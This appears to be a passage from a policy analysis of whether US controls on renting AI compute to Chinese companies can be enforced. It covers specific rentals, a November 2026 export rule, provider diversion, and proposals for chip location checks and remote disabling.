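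The best evidence that revocability repels customers therefore comes from chip sales. Either side can stop sales, as both did in 2026. Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Beijing held back large-scale imports, and about 600,000 of the chips, with nearly as much computing power as all the reported rentals, piled up in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

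McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was a tactic to get better chips. When Beijing was offered better chips, it held back most of those too. This makes it more likely that Beijing really wants independence, although it may have been waiting for an offer of the newer Blackwell generation. Chinese companies have been much keener than Beijing to get the chips. Alibaba and ByteDance wanted the H200, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 each.

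Still, the objection does not apply equally to selling chips and renting computing power. A buyer keeps its chips when sales stop, while a renter loses access, so cautious customers and Beijing should fear a rental cutoff more than a halt in sales.

Heim replies that China will build its own chips whatever the United States does, because it regards a domestic chip industry as an "existential priority." Beijing's subsidies for chipmakers, which Wang and Delach put at up to $70 billion, are evidence for this. A supply that the United States can revoke may add some urgency, but China would have the same motive whatever the United States supplied.

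A provider could reassure its customers with long contracts and a promise not to cut them off, but keeping those commitments would mean giving up some of the control that made renting attractive to Washington.

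## Can access be withdrawn in practice? The evidence

A government can withdraw access to rented compute only if several conditions are met. The provider must be subject to its law and know who the customer really is, and somebody must notice the harmful use. The government must then decide to cut off access, and do so before the customer has finished what it rented the compute to do. The known rentals by Chinese organizations meet some of these conditions much better than others.

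INF Tech's rental in Indonesia is the best documented case. According to PC Gamer, a Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked the 2,300 Nvidia chips involved from Nvidia to Aivres, a Silicon Valley company that builds servers. Aivres sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million, after Indosat found INF Tech as a customer. Inspur, which Washington blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. The lawyers cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* still considered the whole arrangement legal.

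Tencent's rental is larger. The Financial Times, quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*, reported that one customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with Datasection, a Japanese provider, for a "significant portion" of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the deal said the customer was Tencent. Tan describes all 15,000 as B200s, but DIGITIMES reports purchases of 5,000 B200s, plus 10,000 newer B300s for a data center in Sydney.

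ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned an even larger deployment. According to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), it was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider, to install about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, at a possible cost of more than $2.5 billion.

Shenzhen University is at the other extreme. In August 2024 Reuters found a tender document showing that the university had paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. It bought the account through an intermediary. At $5 per chip-hour, that would rent eight H100s for about a month.

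### What the November 2026 rule reaches

US law barely regulated these rentals before November 19, 2026. Since then, a company has needed a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will provide a large amount of compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), counted at one data center or across several that are linked and work as one.

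An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so about 330 reach the limit.

| Customer | Provider | Chips | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Amazon, through an intermediary | Enough money for eight H100s for a month | About 1 percent |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | About 7 times |
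| Tencent | Datasection, Japan and Australia | Part of 15,000 Blackwells | Up to 45 times or more |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 B200s | About 108 times |

(The Tencent figure counts every chip as a B200. The B300s have a higher rating, but Tencent doesn't rent all of the chips.)

The limit is low compared with earlier proposals. Heim and Egan wanted checks to begin at 10^26 operations, and 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform that many. The new rule also measures the size of the cluster instead of the work it has done, so a provider can tell from the contract whether a customer would exceed the limit. It is less clear how to count many small customers. BIS refers to compute for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster expects the counting method to be a main subject of industry comments, which are due by January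 19, 2027.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting them to Tencent on this scale, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. The owner or operator then needs a license, even if the current owner had nothing to do with the original export. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright.

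Providers already serving such customers have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." The United States can refuse to let Indosat have any more American chips, but it cannot log in to the cluster in Jakarta and close INF Tech's account itself.

How much this threat matters depends on the provider's plans. Datasection is expanding, and one of its partnerships gives it priority access to next-generation hardware, according to DIGITIMES, so it has a lot to lose. A provider that built one data center for one Chinese customer, on a contract lasting most of the chips' useful life, might prefer to keep the customer. BIS could still penalize it for breaking the rule, but it is difficult to collect a fine from a company with no American business.

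BIS therefore also threatens the countries where providers operate. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter rules on their own chip purchases. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil already need licenses for advanced chips under the same rule, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

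The new rule largely doesn't cover data centers inside the United States. BIS wrote that it covers data centers "wherever located," but a supplier needs a license only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and selling a chip to a data center in Virginia is none of these. Crowell & Moring describe the older license requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers as covering all destinations outside the United States, so it has the same limit. A Chinese company that loses its cluster in Malaysia can therefore look for one in Virginia, unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act.

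The new rule therefore widens the gap between physical control and regulation. Moving Chinese customers to the United States might even improve control over them, but only if someone used it.

### Knowing the customer, and trusting the provider

Indosat knew it was renting to INF Tech, but Datasection dealt with Tencent through a third party, and Shenzhen University also used an intermediary. In those two cases, the provider's contract may not have named the user. The new rule covers indirect access and requires data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers. "Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a provider cannot protect itself simply by not asking who the user is.

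To tell whether a use is exempt, a provider would have to know who ultimately owns the customer and what the customer is computing. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products people see. ByteDance runs one of the largest in the world, but the same chips can train a language model. Tan reports that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, although they could.

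All of these checks assume that the provider is honest. US officials suspect one such provider, the Singapore company Megaspeed, of passing Nvidia chips on to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and reports that some of the chips may have been sent to China. At the prices reported for the INF Tech and ByteDance servers, $12 billion would buy between 170,000 and 280,000 Blackwell chips. Nvidia told The New York Times in October 2025 that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips.

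If the suspicion is correct, Megaspeed turned a rental business into an export channel. Renting through a foreign provider always begins with exporting chips to the data center, and a dishonest provider can then send them on. Heim and Egan's comparison between exported and rented chips works best for a provider that the United States can inspect and trust, because with a foreign provider it runs the risks of both exporting and renting.

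Inspections could in principle catch this. But in January 2025 the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that BIS had little capacity to enforce its rules. He said it did not know where all the data centers and chips were, and that checking them would be very difficult.

### Who notices

Journalists made all of these rentals public. Reuters read tender documents, and the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times found people willing to talk. There is therefore little public evidence for the kind of monitoring that the case for renting relies on. Providers may still be catching some cases without disclosing them, since a provider that turns a customer away has no reason to announce it.

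Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military is the clearest example of a large provider cutting off a customer over the customer's conduct. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the material was in the Netherlands. Microsoft had completed a review in May without finding that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

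After the report, Microsoft opened a second review. The company examined its own business records, not the customer's data, and found evidence supporting parts of the story, including how much storage the Israeli defense ministry was using in the Netherlands. On September 25, it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

Microsoft was able to turn off particular services for one part of a customer while keeping the rest of that customer's business, and to justify doing so without reading anyone's files. But it needed reporters to tell it where to look, and it did not act until fifty days after they published. The Guardian's sources said that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

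Unit 8200 was mainly storing and searching recordings, not renting thousands of chips to train a model. A training cluster is harder to replace than storage, since few providers have 15,000 Blackwell chips free at short notice. But a customer with a trained model has much less data to move than Unit 8200 did.

### Whether the government acts

In October 2023, BIS asked the public how to regulate rental. It published a rule in November 2026, more than two years after Reuters described Shenzhen University's account and about a year after the Wall Street Journal described INF Tech's cluster. Tan's explanation for the delay is that officials probably did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

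It is hard to tell from outside what changed their minds. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics, and Morrison Foerster mentions worldwide attention to chip smuggling and possible close scrutiny from Congress. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not BIS. BIS may have been reluctant to use its power to withdraw access.

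The US government can act much faster. The Commerce Department issued its order about Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, and the two models did not return until July 1, as Lawfare recounted in October. Anthropic is an American company that keeps its models' weights to itself, so it could end access by turning off its own service. Its customers kept the answers they had already received but had no copy of the models.

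This case involved access to models, so it provides little evidence about chip rental. If Anthropic had rented its customers bare chips, they could have trained their own models and taken them away. But the order shows that the US government will cut off users of an American service at short notice, and foreign customers of American cloud companies have presumably noticed. There seems to be no public case of a government ending a Chinese company's rental of a large AI cluster. The first may come in February, when the 90 days run out.

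### What the customer has already taken

In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). They meant to train AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was looking into the report.

A customer can easily move a trained model from the provider's data center to its own hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single drive and would download in a little over two hours over an ordinary gigabit connection. If the provider cut off access the next morning, the customer would still have the model.

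The 90-day period in the new rule can therefore be long enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations. If Tencent could use all 15,000 of Datasection's chips for one job, and they were B200s running at 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform that many operations in about 86 days. A run that started on the day the rule took effect would finish just before the deadline. ByteDance's 36,000 chips, if they are running, would need about 36 days. INF Tech's much smaller cluster would complete only about a sixth of such a run in 90 days, but it has probably been working since at least November 2025.

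These assumptions are generous, because Tencent has only part of the cluster, the chips are in two countries, and most of them may be busy answering users' questions. But they give a sense of how quickly access would have to be withdrawn, since a large customer can finish a very large training run in the time the US government allows it to apply for a license.

A customer that has been cut off loses future training runs and may also struggle to offer its current model to the public. A server with eight H200s has just about enough memory to run a trillion-weight model for a few users, but a service with millions of users needs thousands of chips. Revocation therefore does the most damage to a company that depends on rented chips every day, and the least to a user who needs one model for a few important tasks, such as designing a weapon. BIS worries most about the second kind of user.

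### Could shipped chips be revoked too?

Heim and Egan's case against exporting chips depends on the seller having no control after delivery. That is broadly true today, but engineers can build some control into a chip.

The simplest kind lets the seller check where the chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 kilometers away and cannot be in China. A slow answer proves less, because a busy network may have caused the delay.

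In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets data center operators monitor their chips, including their location. Operators choose whether to install it, so a smuggler presumably would not. Nvidia also said it cannot use the software to turn a chip off.

As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the bipartisan Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering. The bill would also direct the department to study further security features, but it would not require a way to disable chips remotely.

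Building an off switch into exported chips is technically plausible. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report for CNAS, Aarne, Fist and Withers discuss chips that would need a renewed digital license to keep working at full power. A seller could then restrict a chip by not renewing its license, without needing a connection to it at that moment. They think existing chips already have much of the necessary technology, but it would have to withstand an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of time to attack it. Renting has a large advantage here because the customer never has physical access to the chip.

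Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that hackers would eventually find any built-in way to disable a chip, and compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption device that gave the authorities access and proved to have security flaws. The objection is serious because a single flaw could expose hospitals and banks as well as smugglers. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because Beijing was already suspicious of the H20 and a chip that Washington can turn off would be hard to sell in China.

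Location checks would help most in a case like Megaspeed's, where the question is whether the chips are still in the data center. They would not have helped with INF Tech, because the chips it uses are in Jakarta, where Indosat said they would be, while INF Tech itself is in Shanghai.
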